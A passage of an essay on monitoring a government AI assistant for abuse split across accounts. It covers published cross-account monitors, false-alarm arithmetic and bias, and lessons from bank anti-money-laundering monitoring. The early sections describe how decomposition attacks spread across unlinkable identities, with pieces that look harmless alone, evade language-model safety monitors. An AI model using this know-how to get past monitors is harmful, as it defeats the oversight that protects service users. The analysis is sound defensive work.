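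An account-level detector fails if the attacker uses a new account for each piece of the work. Several of the researchers who created the 2025 benchmark on covert attackers have since built a cross-account detector. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) call it an online stateful monitor in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*. "Online" means it works as requests arrive, so it can refuse one before the attacker gets an answer. "Stateful" means it keeps information from earlier requests.

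For each new request, it goes through five steps:

1. An ordinary safety monitor reads the current conversation and gives it a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. A program turns the conversation into an embedding.
3. The program compares the embedding with the centres of existing clusters, which are groups of earlier conversations with similar content, and assigns the request to the nearest one. If no cluster is near enough, it starts a new one.
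4. It adds the request and its score to the cluster's evidence buffer.
5. If the request or the cluster looks suspicious enough, a second monitor reads the strongest evidence in the cluster together and decides whether to allow the request.

The third step depends on a measure of similarity. If $e_t$ is the embedding of the new request and $c_j$ is the centre of cluster $j$, the program picks the cluster

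$$j^\star = \arg\max_{j} \langle e_t, c_j \rangle$$

The angle brackets stand for a dot product, in which the program multiplies each number in one list by the matching number in the other and adds up the results. The rest of the formula means "choose the cluster for which this total is largest". Real embeddings contain many numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the new request is $(0.8, 0.6)$, a cluster about rent has its centre at $(1, 0)$, and a cluster about driving licences has its centre at $(0, 1)$. The dot products are $0.8 \times 1 + 0.6 \times 0 = 0.8$ for rent and $0.8 \times 0 + 0.6 \times 1 = 0.6$ for licences. If the minimum for joining a cluster is 0.7, the request joins the rent cluster, and the cluster's centre moves slightly towards the request. If the minimum is 0.9, the request starts a new cluster.

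Brown and colleagues use clusters because comparing every request with every earlier conversation would be too slow for live traffic, and there are far fewer cluster centres than conversations. In their runs, the amount of stored data grew with the number of clusters.

Each entry in the buffer that the second monitor receives contains a clipped piece of the conversation, a session identifier and the suspicion score. The program removes exact duplicates and sorts the rest from most to least suspicious. It calls the second monitor when the new request scores high, though not high enough for an outright refusal. It also does so when suspicion has built up in the cluster, meaning that the $k$ highest scores in the buffer add up to a total that passes a threshold and at least $k$ entries are above some minimum. With $k = 3$ and a threshold of 1.5 (invented values), scores of 0.60, 0.55 and 0.50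 would add up to 1.65 and trigger a review, even though none of the three conversations was suspicious enough to stop on its own.

The second monitor is a language model instructed to treat harmful steps in several different sessions as much stronger evidence than repetition within one session. This makes sense for cyberattacks, where few innocent people ask for such steps. It is harder to apply to benefits, because many people would ask honest questions after a change to the savings rules, and their sessions would form a large cluster and seem to corroborate one another.

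The suspicion scores are supposed to prevent a false alarm here. If the ordinary monitor gives questions about savings a score near zero, the cluster never reaches the threshold. But a fraud ring asking the same questions would get the same low scores and also go undetected. The design works only if each piece of an attack looks at least slightly suspicious. Brown and colleagues similarly write that their monitor helps if the pieces leave enough repeated, related evidence.

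### What cross-account monitoring catches

Brown and colleagues tested the monitor by having an AI system split cybersecurity tasks between separate conversations, which they hid among harmless ones from coding agents and web chats. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any harmful request in it, and a harmless conversation as a false positive if the monitor refused anything in it. For comparison, they ran an ordinary monitor that used the same language model but judged one conversation at a time.

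With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the new monitor caught 65.8% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1.47%, while the ordinary monitor caught 55% at the same rate. At a looser setting, the new monitor caught 85.0% of attacks with 4.30% false positives, while the ordinary monitor produced 9.01% false positives when it caught as many. When the ratio was ten to one, the new monitor caught between 81.1% and 87.2% of attacks at false positive rates of 2.35% to 3.09%, and the ordinary monitor caught 75.0% at 2.72%.

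The improvement is modest, at around ten points of recall. Brown and colleagues say that it shrinks as harmless traffic grows. The recall figures they quote don't show this clearly, because the results for the two levels of traffic come from different false positive rates. But there is good reason to expect it, since more harmless traffic puts more harmless conversations in every cluster, and some of them will have middling scores. A government service would have far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, which is well outside the range they tested.

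The monitor also caught attacks sooner. By the researchers' measure, attackers took 25.4 harmful steps before detection, compared with 37.2 under the ordinary monitor, although that monitor was set to a level where it caught only 68.3% of attacks. Early detection matters less when someone is collecting facts about savings rules than when someone is breaking into a computer system. It would also matter for record probing, because each answer the attacker receives discloses something about another person.

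For about 99% of requests, the extra delay was negligible. The rest had to wait for the second monitor. On a public service, those slower requests would often be delayed partly because of what strangers had asked.

*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes the idea further by assuming that the service has no reliable information about users' identities. It computes two embeddings for every request. The first represents the request's literal meaning. The second comes from a model trained to place pieces of the same harmful plan close together, even when they are about different subjects. If a new request is almost identical in meaning to an earlier one, TwinGate repeats the earlier decision. Otherwise, it blocks the request if its second embedding is close enough to that of any earlier request.

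TwinGate intercepted at least one piece of about 77% of attacks, with false positives below 0.2%. These results aren't comparable with the online stateful monitor's, although they look much better, because Sun and colleagues counted false positives per request, Brown and colleagues counted them per conversation, and the tests used different attacks. TwinGate also learned from thousands of examples of harmful plans broken into pieces, and a benefits agency would need to find or create a similar collection for fraud. Repeating earlier decisions saves work and keeps treatment consistent, but if the system once wrongly blocks a question about savings, it will also block the next person who asks nearly the same thing.

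The most discouraging result for cross-account detection comes from *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which has the same lead author. They tested ten policies, including adapted versions of TwinGate and the online stateful monitor, and found that none could stop attackers with unlinkable identities while wrongly blocking at most 1% of innocent requests for the same pieces. Their tasks were synthetic programming problems, and they made the innocent requests as hard as possible to tell from the attackers' requests. That design may be too pessimistic for cyberattacks, but it seems about right for a benefits assistant, where fraudsters and honest claimants ask the same questions. One of the few things they think would help is reliably linking identities, which cross-account detectors were supposed to make unnecessary.

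### What each detector has to keep

All of these detectors have to read every session once if they cover every user. They differ in what remains afterwards.

| Detector | What it needs to know about identity | What it keeps between sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Magnet | Which account each session belongs to | One bit per listed component for each account |
| 50-message buffer | Which sessions to consider together | The original wording of up to 50 unusual messages per bundle of sessions |
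| Online stateful monitor | Nothing about the person, only which session a request came from | Cluster centres, plus clipped text, a session identifier and a score for the requests in each buffer |
| TwinGate | Nothing | Two embeddings and a decision for every request from everyone |

Magnet therefore needs a user's identity, though it can keep just a few bits about that user. The online stateful monitor works without identities but keeps the content of requests, which could come from anyone. How much it keeps is not entirely clear, because the published algorithm adds every request to a buffer, while the text mentions only suspicious ones. Discarding everything with a low score would protect most users of a coding service. It would work less well for a benefits service, where a schemer's early questions would also get low scores, so the service would delete that evidence along with everyone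 else's questions.

TwinGate shows that a cross-account detector can store embeddings instead of text. This is an improvement, since nobody can read people's questions directly from the database. But an embedding still captures a question's meaning well enough for the system to recognise a similar one, so someone with the database and the same software could test whether anyone had asked about, say, appealing a deportation order. If the service also stored a time or network address with each embedding, it might be possible to work out who had asked.

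The designs also differ in whose behaviour leads to a flag. Magnet flags an account because of what the assistant produced for that account, and the agency can give a reason that the person could dispute, such as "you obtained these three items out of four". With a cross-account detector, the assistant might answer a question on Monday and refuse the same question on Thursday because strangers asked something similar in between. To explain that refusal fully, the agency would have to describe other people's conversations, which it presumably couldn't do.

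GOV.UK Chat could run either kind of detector on the conversations it already stores. If it ran only Magnet, it would need each user's code and a few bytes per person, but it would not need to keep the conversations for abuse detection. Based on its privacy notice, America.gov could run neither. To run one, it would have to require people to sign in before chatting or start keeping anonymous visitors' questions, as text or embeddings, for at least as long as a slow campaign lasts.

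## False alarms when a whole population is monitored

Nearly everyone who uses a government assistant is innocent, so even a small false positive rate can produce far more false flags than there are abusers. In Magnet's test, about 95% of its flags were correct. On a national service, with the same error rates, more than 99% of the accounts it flagged could be innocent.

### From a test to a million users

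A detector's precision depends on its recall $R$, its false positive rate $F$, and the share of users who are abusive, $p$:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{pR}{pR + (1-p)F}$$

The numerator is the share of all users whom the detector flags correctly, and the denominator is the share whom it flags at all. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) gives this formula for rare events in general, and *PreAct-Bench* (2026) applies it to monitors of language models. Doctors face the same problem when they screen for rare diseases.

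Suppose a service has one million users and 100 of them are abusive (an invented figure, since nobody knows the real one). In its test, Magnet had a recall of 75%. Its false positive rate was about 3.6%, assuming that Isak and Dressman used equal numbers of attacks and harmless histories. At these rates, it would catch 75 abusers and flag about 36,000 innocent people. About one flag in 480 would be correct, a precision of about 0.2%.

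The detector is no worse than it was in the test. Only the share of abusers has changed.

| Abusers among a million users | Abusers caught | Innocent people flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 (the share in the test) | 375,000 | 17,900 | 95% |
| 10,000 | 7,500 | 35,400 | 17.5% |
| 1,000 | 750 | 35,700 | 2.1% |
| 100 | 75 | 35,700 | 0.2% |

With 100 abusers in the population, at least half the flags would be right only if the detector flagged no more than 75 innocent people. That is a false positive rate of about 0.0075%, nearly 500 times lower than Magnet's. It would also be hard to show that a detector had reached this rate, because a tester who wanted 95% confidence would have to run it on about 40,000 harmless histories without a single false alarm. If Magnet's test contained 168 harmless histories and six false flags, its true rate could be anywhere from about 1.6% to 7.6%.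 The estimate of 36,000 false flags could therefore be as low as 16,000 or as high as 76,000, but precision would stay below 0.5% across that range.

Researchers don't usually aim for rates this low. Pramod and colleagues, for example, set their limit on false positives at 10%. The same limit applied to accounts would allow 100,000 false flags here.

In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026), one detector ranked an attacked run above a harmless one about 88% of the time. But when 2% of runs were attacks, it produced 12.2 false alerts for every true one. If only 0.1% of runs were attacks, the paper calculated that 0.4% of the detector's alerts would be true. Abusers in the example above are ten times rarer than attacks at that 0.1% rate.

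False flags can also mislead an agency about how much abuse it has. In the example, Magnet would flag 3.6% of users when only 0.01% are abusive. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) shows that when violations are rare, false positives cause most of the error in estimates of their prevalence and push those estimates upward. An agency can correct for this by subtracting the false flags it expects, but only if it knows the false positive rate precisely. Magnet's test doesn't measure that rate precisely enough, because the agency would have to subtract somewhere between 16,000 and 76,000 false flags from a total of 36,000. An official could then, in good faith, cite 36,000 suspicious accounts when asking for a larger monitoring budget.

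### Refusing conversations

The cross-account monitor that Brown and colleagues built refuses requests as they arrive, so a false alarm means refusing a request in an innocent conversation. Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations a month, including 100 slow campaigns. At the stricter of the two settings described earlier, the monitor would catch about 66 campaigns and refuse requests in about 147,000 innocent conversations, or roughly 2,200 for each campaign caught. An ordinary monitor, which doesn't compare accounts, would catch 11 fewer campaigns while refusing requests in the same number of innocent conversations.

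If the service has a million users who each start ten conversations a month, and the refusals are distributed at random, about 14% of users would be refused at least once in a given month. More likely, a smaller number of people would be refused repeatedly because their questions resemble an attack.

These figures may overstate how well the monitor would perform, because its advantage shrinks as harmless traffic grows. If each of the 100 campaigns involved ten conversations, honest conversations would outnumber harmful ones by 10,000 to one, compared with at most 100 to one in the test.

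Both calculations also use error rates measured on traffic very different from citizens' questions. The false positive rate on a government service could be much lower, because a question about renewing a passport looks nothing like an attack. For benefit fraud it could be higher, because honest claimants and fraudsters ask the same questions. The totals are therefore poor forecasts, but a detector's error rate would have to be hundreds of times lower than Magnet's for most of its flags to be correct.

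### Whom a detector flags by mistake

People who use a service heavily are at particular risk of false alarms. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) models a system that checks everyone against a long list of yes/no signs and flags anyone who matches enough of them. In the paper's main example, there are 1,000 signs, and an innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching each one, so the average innocent person matches five. The system flags anyone with at least 15 matches, three times that average. In a city of a million innocent people, it would flag about 226.

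The number of false flags rises steeply as records accumulate. If the average innocent person came to match ten signs instead of five, the same formula would give about 83,000 false flags. Magnet is exposed to this problem because its bits never switch off, and it would most affect people who have relied on benefits for years, perhaps because of a disability.

Pollanen also compares two neighbourhoods of 100,000 innocent people. One is under heavier surveillance, which makes its residents four times as likely to match each sign. With 100 signs and a threshold of three matches, the system flags about 1,400 people in the less monitored neighbourhood and 32,300 in the more monitored one, or 23 times as many. The numbers are illustrative and assume that the signs are independent, but the same mechanism would apply to a welfare adviser's account.

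Carers may also trigger false alarms. A woman who looks after her father may ask how to see his pension record, change the account it is paid into and deal with the agency in his name. Somebody planning to take over his account would want to know the same things.

Journalists and researchers ask how people cheat the system, or test whether the assistant will explain it. A filter may flag their questions because of the subject, regardless of the purpose. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), the model MiniMax misclassified 27 of 173 passages that quoted hate speech to challenge it, even though it noted in its explanations that the speech was quoted. A reporter who pastes in a fraudster's message and asks whether the scheme would work could set off a fraud filter in the same way.

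Some people ask again because they didn't understand. Repetition adds nothing to a Magnet total, but it may count against them with the cross-account monitor. Brown and colleagues had testers try to defeat that monitor for two months, and found that it caught attackers partly because they retried variants of the same request in new sessions. A confused claimant who rewords a question five times over a week produces a similar pattern, and the last four attempts look more suspicious if the first was refused.

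### Language and disability

Neither Isak and Dressman nor Brown and colleagues report false positives by language or disability. The closest evidence is on filters that score one message at a time, which is relevant because the cross-account monitor starts from such a filter's suspicion score.

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reports hate-speech tests of five openly available moderation systems in eleven languages. The tests for false flags used harmless sentences that resemble hate speech, so the rates are far higher than they would be on ordinary messages. A small safety model wrongly flagged between 40% and 50% of these sentences in ten of the languages. In the eleventh, Hindi written in Latin letters, it flagged only 23%, but it also missed 72% of the subtler hate speech, compared with 15% in English. The model apparently had trouble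 recognising hate in Hindi written this way. An agency that looked only at false flags would conclude that these Hindi speakers got the best service, and an abuser could evade the filter by writing as they do.

Other results also show no consistent bias against speakers of less common languages. In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.2 refused 169 neutral prompts in English and none in Swahili. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested ten models in 12 South Asian languages and found that only 12.8% of prompts received the same safety verdict in every language. Some models refused harmless prompts too often in less well-supported scripts.

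Evidence on dialect is just as mixed. Sabadin and colleagues cite research in which classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive. But *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) found that writing in dialect reduced a model's refusals almost to zero. It also found that stating that the user was Black increased refusals.

An agency would therefore have to test its own detector in the languages its users write in, with enough cases to tell real differences between languages from chance. Sabadin and colleagues simulated ten languages with the same true error rate of 10% and found that, with 100 test cases per language, the best and worst measured error rates would typically differ by about nine percentage points by chance alone.

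For disability, the most specific evidence comes from a tool for detecting AI-written text. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated*, ran about 60,000 Reddit posts through the tool, which dates from 2019. It flagged 1.9% of posts from autism forums and 1.5% of posts from general ones. When they cut the posts to equal length and adjusted for other features of the text, posts from the autism forums had 50% higher odds of being flagged. The tool is old and wasn't designed to detect abuse, so this shows only that an unusual writing style can affect an automated judgment.

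The subject of a question may cause more false alarms than its style. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025) cites several studies in which models labelled neutral or positive discussion of disability as toxic. People asking about disability benefits have to mention disability, so a monitoring system with the same flaw could wrongly flag them.

### Raising the threshold

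Defenders of monitoring can reply that an agency doesn't have to accept the error rates in a published test. The simplest change is to require more evidence before flagging anyone. At its looser setting, the cross-account monitor would catch 85 of the 100 campaigns and refuse something in 430,000 innocent conversations a month. The stricter setting would catch only 66 campaigns. That may well be worth it to reduce false alarms, but the monitor would still refuse something in 147,000 innocent conversations a month.

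A higher threshold can also make the remaining errors less equal. If Pollanen's system required five matches instead of three, false flags would fall from about 1,400 to 17 in the less watched neighbourhood and from 32,300 to about 5,300 in the more watched one. Both would benefit, but the more watched neighbourhood would then have about 300 times as many false flags as the other. Registering advisers and judging their accounts separately would probably help them more than any change to the general threshold.

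### Checking in stages

An agency can also treat a flag as a reason for a second check. If each stage passes on a share $r_i$ of the real abusers who reach it and a share $f_i$ of the innocent people, the whole process has

$$R = r_1 r_2 r_3 \dots \qquad F = f_1 f_2 f_3 \dots$$

Both rates shrink, but a good second stage shrinks $F$ much faster. Suppose Magnet's flags go to a second automated check that keeps 90% of the abusers and 5% of the innocent people. Staff then review the remaining cases, upholding the flag for 90% of the abusers and 2% of the innocent people. (The rates for these two stages are invented.)

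| After this stage | Abusers still flagged | Innocent people still flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnet | 75 | 35,700 | 0.2% |
| Second automated check | 68 | 1,790 | 3.6% |
| Staff review | 61 | 36 | 63% |

The process would miss 14 more abusers than Magnet alone, but most of the final flags would be right. At half an hour per case, reviewing all of Magnet's flags would take about 17,900 hours, or 11 full-time staff for a year. With the second check, review would take about 930 hours.

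This is the defenders' best reply, but it depends on the second check making different mistakes from the first. Both may flag a claimant with a messy separation and irregular wages. If the second check flagged 30% of the innocent people flagged by the first, instead of 5%, staff would have about 10,800 cases to review, which would take 5,400 hours.

Staff would also need conversations to review, so staged checking would give up much of the privacy that Magnet allows. In the example, staff would read the records of nearly 1,800 innocent people to find 68 abusers. The 2% error rate is optimistic if staff have only the conversations to judge from. Reviewers would do better to wait until someone submits a claim and then check whether it is true.

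Staged checks work on commercial traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter whose lightweight first stage screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. In one version, about 10% of traffic reached the second stage. The final version flagged 0.05% of live traffic in a trial, compared with 0.38% for an earlier system. But the filter judges single exchanges and looks for help with weapons such as chemical and biological ones, which few innocent people ask for. Even if an account-level fraud detector with Magnet's recall had a false positive rate of only 0.05%, it would flag 500 innocent people along with the 75 abusers, so its precision would be 13%.

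### Milder responses and appeals

False alarms matter less if little happens to the people flagged. An agency could ask flagged users to confirm their identity before continuing. This would stop some people using stolen accounts, but not someone who plans to lie under their own name.

An identity check is also harsher for people who lack a current document or a suitable phone. If 2% (another invented figure) of the 36,000 innocent people couldn't complete it, about 700 would lose access, more than nine for every abuser flagged. Offering to connect the person with a human adviser would be gentler and would help anyone who was merely confused, but it wouldn't do much to stop an abuser.

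Appeals can correct some errors afterwards. Anthropic (2026) reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, about 11% of those appealed. In the previous six months, it overturned 1,700 bans from 52,000 appeals, or about 3%. These bans cover every kind of violation, and the figures don't give an error rate, because most banned users never appealed. Some were presumably abusers who opened another account, while others may have been innocent people who gave up. Someone wrongly banned from Claude can use another chatbot while they wait for a decision, but a benefits claimant can't apply to another agency.

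## What banks learned from watching for split-up payments

Banks were looking for abuse split into harmless-looking pieces long before chatbots existed. A drug dealer who deposits $50,000 in cash at an American bank will trigger a report to the government, so he may deposit $9,000 at a time instead. Each deposit could be a restaurant's weekend takings. Splitting deposits to avoid the report is legally known as structuring. It is the closest precedent for a slow campaign, because in both cases the evidence appears only when someone adds up the pieces.

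### From a deposit to a report

The American rules come from a 1970 law usually called the Bank Secrecy Act. If a customer pays in or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day, the bank must send a currency transaction report to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury. The bank must identify the customer and file the report even if it suspects nothing. According to FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, a manual for bank examiners, the report must include a specific identifying detail, such as a driving licence number, and "known customer" is not enough.

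eCFR's *§ 1010.313 Aggregation* requires a bank to treat cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person and total more than $10,000 in a business day. If someone deposits $4,000 in cash at each of three branches on a Tuesday and the bank knows this, it must report a single $12,000 deposit.

If the same person deposits $4,000 in cash on Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday, the bank files no cash report. The person may still have broken the law, because the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) forbids structuring "for the purpose of evading" the reporting rules. Without that purpose, the deposits are legal. A restaurant that deposits $9,000 every Monday because that is what it took in over the weekend has done nothing wrong, although its deposits may look just like those of someone evading the rules.

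To find structuring across several days, banks use software that tracks transactions over a longer period. A rule might raise an alert when an account receives five cash deposits of between $8,000 and $10,000 in a month (the numbers are invented). According to Swift, which runs a messaging network for banks, an investigator usually then reviews the alert and either discards it, refers it to a team that checks customers' backgrounds, or reports it to the authorities.

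In the United States, that last step is a suspicious activity report, which also goes to FinCEN. The law forbids the bank from telling the customer about it. The secrecy stops a launderer from moving the money before the police arrive, but it also means an honest restaurant owner never learns there is a report to correct.

### What investigators do with the reports

American institutions filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in the year to September 2025, up from 4.3 million three years earlier, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). They also filed 21.5 million cash reports.

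Investigators use this data, which FinCEN says was searched 63.9 million times in the year. In 88.6% of the cases opened by criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, a financial institution had already filed at least one report associated with the main subject. There is little reason to doubt these official counts, but they measure how many investigations involve a report, not how many reports help an investigation. Someone under investigation for money laundering has usually moved a lot of money, so a report from at least one bank is to be expected. A more telling IRS figure is that 11.7% of its criminal investigations began with one of these reports.

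The share of reports that investigators use is harder to measure. FinCEN lists five FBI programmes, covering areas such as complex fraud, terrorism and corruption, and counts the suspicious activity reports that include their subjects. The total is about 20,000, or 0.4% of a year's filings. The true share must be higher, because tax investigators, local police and other parts of the FBI also use the reports. But it would have to be many times higher for most reports to be useful.

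The available figure for false alerts is much weaker. FF News repeats an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that more than 90% of alerts at most banks are false, and that nobody acts on 80 to 90% of the resulting reports. If both figures are right, no more than one or two alerts in a hundred lead to any action. FF News took the estimate from a paper by NetGuardians, which sells monitoring software and has an interest in making existing systems look bad. Still, the rough size is believable, because the previous section's formula gives low precision whenever the crime is rare.

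The money recovered doesn't settle the matter either. One FinCEN programme returned $95.5 million to victims in the year, out of $362.6 million they had reported stolen. The programme acts on referrals made on behalf of victims, so its results show the value of reporting a theft quickly but little about alerts. Tax investigators seized assets worth $799 million on average over three years in cases where a report existed, but nobody knows how much of this they would have found without the report.

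Reports therefore seem to be valuable mostly as an archive that investigators search once they have someone in mind. FinCEN's search tool is open to 464 agencies. The archive is useful, but copying it for government AI services would be uncomfortable, because almost any record of citizens' behaviour would help investigators who could search it later.

### More reports, unknown results

The Dutch national audit office, the Algemene Rekenkamer, thoroughly reviewed this kind of monitoring in *Gevolgen groot, opbrengsten onbekend* ("Large consequences, unknown results", 2026). The audit found that banks' reports rose from almost 250,000 in 2020 to more than 530,000 in 2024, after ING and ABN Amro had paid hundreds of millions of euros to settle cases over lax checks. In 2024, the eight banks it examined spent about €1.6 billion on these controls and had the equivalent of about 13,000 full-time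 staff working on them.

The financial intelligence unit that receives the reports had 64. It doesn't know which reports nobody has looked at. The auditors couldn't establish how many reports concerned money laundering or how much money was involved, and they found no evaluation of what the whole system achieves. After years of heavy spending, the Dutch government can't show that the system works, though it may, since a criminal who is put off opening an account leaves no trace.

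The auditors also scored the quality of reports from 2023 on a scale of 1 to 6. Average scores at five larger banks ranged from 4.9 down to 2.7. At one big bank, quality dropped when it submitted a large batch of reports at once, mostly because staff used standard text with no explanation. The auditors saw signs that such batches resulted from deadlines the bank had agreed with its supervisor, the Dutch central bank.

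Banks' incentives make this unsurprising. In July 2026, the central bank fined ABN Amro €8.5 million for inadequately monitoring some high-risk customers (NL Times, *ABN Amro fined €8.5 million for inadequate money laundering checks*, 2026). The fine may well have been deserved, but a useless report about an innocent customer costs the bank far less. The central bank acknowledges that it has contributed to banks' avoidance of risk.

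Staff costs have put some limit on how much banks check. Large Dutch banks now expect to cut about 2,600 of these jobs within two years as AI takes over routine work, according to DutchNews' *Banks urged to focus money laundering checks on high risk cases* (2026). Using AI will save money, but it will also make questioning more people cheaper.

### Customers who lose their accounts

The database of Dutch reports is a state secret, so the auditors invented examples based on what they had read. In one, a man makes ten cash deposits totalling €19,000 and says the money came from wedding guests. The bank accepts that cash gifts are normal in his culture but reports him because it can't rule out money laundering. In another, a woman receives about €150 in small payments from relatives, which she says will help pay for a sister's operation in Iraq. She stops answering the bank's questions, and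 it closes her account. In a third, a bank suspects that a customer is a victim of sexual exploitation and closes her account.

Of 217 real reports of suspected money laundering, 61.8% concerned someone with a foreign-sounding surname, which the auditors considered out of proportion to the population. Mosques and migrant churches described more frequent and more intrusive checks than Catholic and Protestant churches. The auditors call this an indication, but not proof, of discrimination. They did not examine the banks' own criteria, and banks have to consider official lists of high-risk countries. But they argue that treating groups differently needs a justification, which nobody can offer while the system's effectiveness is unknown.

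The auditors also interviewed 149 owners of hospitality businesses, a sector they chose because its large cash flows make laundering more likely. Yet 70% of the owners said that their bank had never checked them, so they apparently had less trouble with their banks than the mosques did.

Dutch law tries to separate a flag from an accusation. Banks report "unusual" transactions, and the authorities decide which are "suspicious". FEC's *OT/VT-narratief* (2024), an official account of the system, explains that lawmakers avoided the word "suspicious" for banks' reports because it would label the customer a criminal in advance, when that judgement belongs to the police. The distinction is sensible but hasn't protected customers much, because a bank can close an account before the police have formed any judgement.

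### Five banks pool their payments

A bank that monitors its own customers perfectly can still miss a scheme that runs through several banks. For example, a company might pay an invoice from a supplier that uses a second bank. The supplier then pays a contractor that uses a third, and the contractor returns the money to the company's owner. Each bank sees only what looks like an ordinary business payment.

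In July 2020, ING, Rabobank, ABN Amro, Triodos and de Volksbank set up Transaction Monitoring Netherlands (TMNL) to find such patterns, as *Dutch Banks Forge Ahead with Joint Transaction Monitoring* (2020) reported. Together, the banks handled 9.8 billion payments a year, according to Computer Weekly's *Dutch banking's transaction monitoring utility gets green light*. TMNL planned to start with corporate customers. It ran its models on the combined data and sent alerts to the banks, which could file reports.

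The evidence that this worked is thin. *Information Technology Sharing Tools for Bank Institutions to Detect Financial Crimes* quotes TMNL's head, Norbert Siegers, as saying that some alerts led to reports that prompted further investigation by the authorities. The head of the Dutch financial intelligence unit praised the project in the same article. Both had reason to want it to succeed, and "some" doesn't indicate how many alerts led to investigations.

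The Dutch government wanted a law that would allow banks to pool nearly everyone's transactions. The country's data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2020), objected that the measures in an early draft were out of proportion to their aim. By October 2022 it was warning of "unprecedented mass surveillance" and a "banking dragnet", as IAPP's *Dutch DPA says money laundering bill would cause ‘unprecedented mass surveillance’* (2022) reported.

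In a submission to parliament, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens compared the plan to frisking every payment, although only a small percentage have anything to do with laundering. It argued that merely departing from the norm would become suspicious, and that later governments might use the system for other purposes. It also feared that people whom the banks classed as high-risk, rightly or wrongly, would become "unbankable", with an expensive court case as their only remedy. A more accurate detector would wrongly exclude fewer people, but it would not address the other objections.

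The EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation then superseded the bill. It lets institutions share data, but on different terms from the bill's. The Dutch government set out the differences in *Verschillen en overeenkomsten bepaling over gezamenlijke transactiemonitoring*.

| | Dutch bill | EU regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Whose data | Every customer's, except private individuals' transactions under €100 | Customers linked to a higher risk, or who need further checks to settle whether they are |
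| Which data | Transactions only | Transactions, customer details, company owners and suspicious transactions |
| Official check before sharing starts | None | Supervisors verify the safeguards, with the data protection authority where appropriate |
| Automation | No automated decisions | No AI or algorithms without human intervention |

In February 2024, a Dutch newspaper reported that TMNL's approach didn't comply with the regulation (Mondaq, *Joint approach to money laundering by Dutch banks under fire*). The banks reached the same conclusion and began winding TMNL down that July (O'Donoghue, 2024, *Shock as Dutch banks' AML coalition, TMNL winds down operations*). The Dutch financial intelligence unit called the decision premature, pointing to schemes that use criminal cash to pay workers in care, parcel delivery and construction (O'Donoghue, 2024, *Dutch FIU laments 'premature' wind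 down of TMNL*).

The EU's limit protects most customers, but it also removes much of the reason for pooling data. TMNL was supposed to find schemes that no bank had noticed, and a pool made up mainly of customers whom banks already consider risky is unlikely to reveal many of them. A cross-account detector on a government chatbot would face the same trade-off between privacy and detection.

In January 2025, the Dutch finance minister said he wanted banks to work together against money laundering again (NL Times, *Minister wants banks to team up against money laundering, despite privacy concerns*, 2025). The sharing rule applies from 10 July 2027, and the EDPB, which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, is writing guidelines on it with the EU's anti-money-laundering authority. They plan to consult on a draft in the first half of 2027, so banks may not have final guidance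 when the rule takes effect (MLex, 2026).

### How far the comparison holds

Monitoring payments is technically much easier than monitoring conversations. A payment has an amount, a date and an account at each end, and adding up amounts takes no judgement. A question about savings rules has no amount, so a language model has to assess what it is evidence of. Banks also work under a law that sets a published limit and makes evading it an offence. It isn't an offence to ask a benefits assistant ten separate questions, so even a detector that correctly inferred every user's intentions would mostly find people who hadn't yet done anything illegal.

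Payment records and conversations with an AI service differ less in privacy than it seems. In Computer Weekly's *Dutch privacy watchdog tells banks not to use customer payment data*, a board member of the Dutch data protection authority said that "payment details really give a complete picture of someone's life". A payment to a clinic or a mosque can reveal illness or belief as clearly as a sentence can. But conversations also record things that people consider and never do. Someone might ask how leaving a violent husband would affect her housing benefit and then stay with him, and her bank would have no record of the question.

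A more important difference is that a bank is not part of the state. Banks see every payment but send the authorities only the ones they report. HRIF.EU (2026), a campaign group, wants to preserve that filter as the EU standardises the reports. It argues that a first report should explain the specific suspicion, and that the authorities should then request further account history only where they need it. When the state runs the chatbot, it holds all the conversations from the start. An agency could imitate the filter by keeping stored conversations from its fraud staff unless they give a reason for each one they ask to see, but it could later relax its own rule.

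An agency should also be wary of copying the ban on telling customers they have been flagged. Secrecy makes sense for a bank because a customer who is warned could move the money overnight. A benefits agency can usually check a claim before paying it, so telling someone about a flag is less risky, and people can't appeal a flag they don't know about.

The Dutch problem with the volume of reports carries over more directly, because it had little to do with payments. Banks had strong reasons to report too much, the unit receiving the reports couldn't keep up, and nobody tracked the results. An agency afraid of a fraud scandal would have similar reasons to flag too many people. It could avoid some of these problems by recording the outcome of every flag from the first day, including whether the flag was wrong, and by raising no more flags than its staff can investigate.

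Banks' monitoring of cash payments is the best model for catching people who probe for other people's records. For this abuse, a simple count of lookups would work better than Magnet. Each lookup is structured data, with an account, a file and a time, so the agency could count lookups without reading the conversations. Abusers would learn to stay just below the limit, as launderers do with the $10,000 reporting threshold, so the agency would need a count over several months as well as a daily one.

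## What welfare fraud detection found and whom it harmed

A welfare agency that suspects fraud can decide the case itself, stop the payments and demand money back, whereas a bank that suspects a customer reports the case to someone else. Several governments have linked citizens' records to find benefit fraud, and their mistakes are unusually well documented because many led to court cases or public inquiries.

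### Debts calculated from averages

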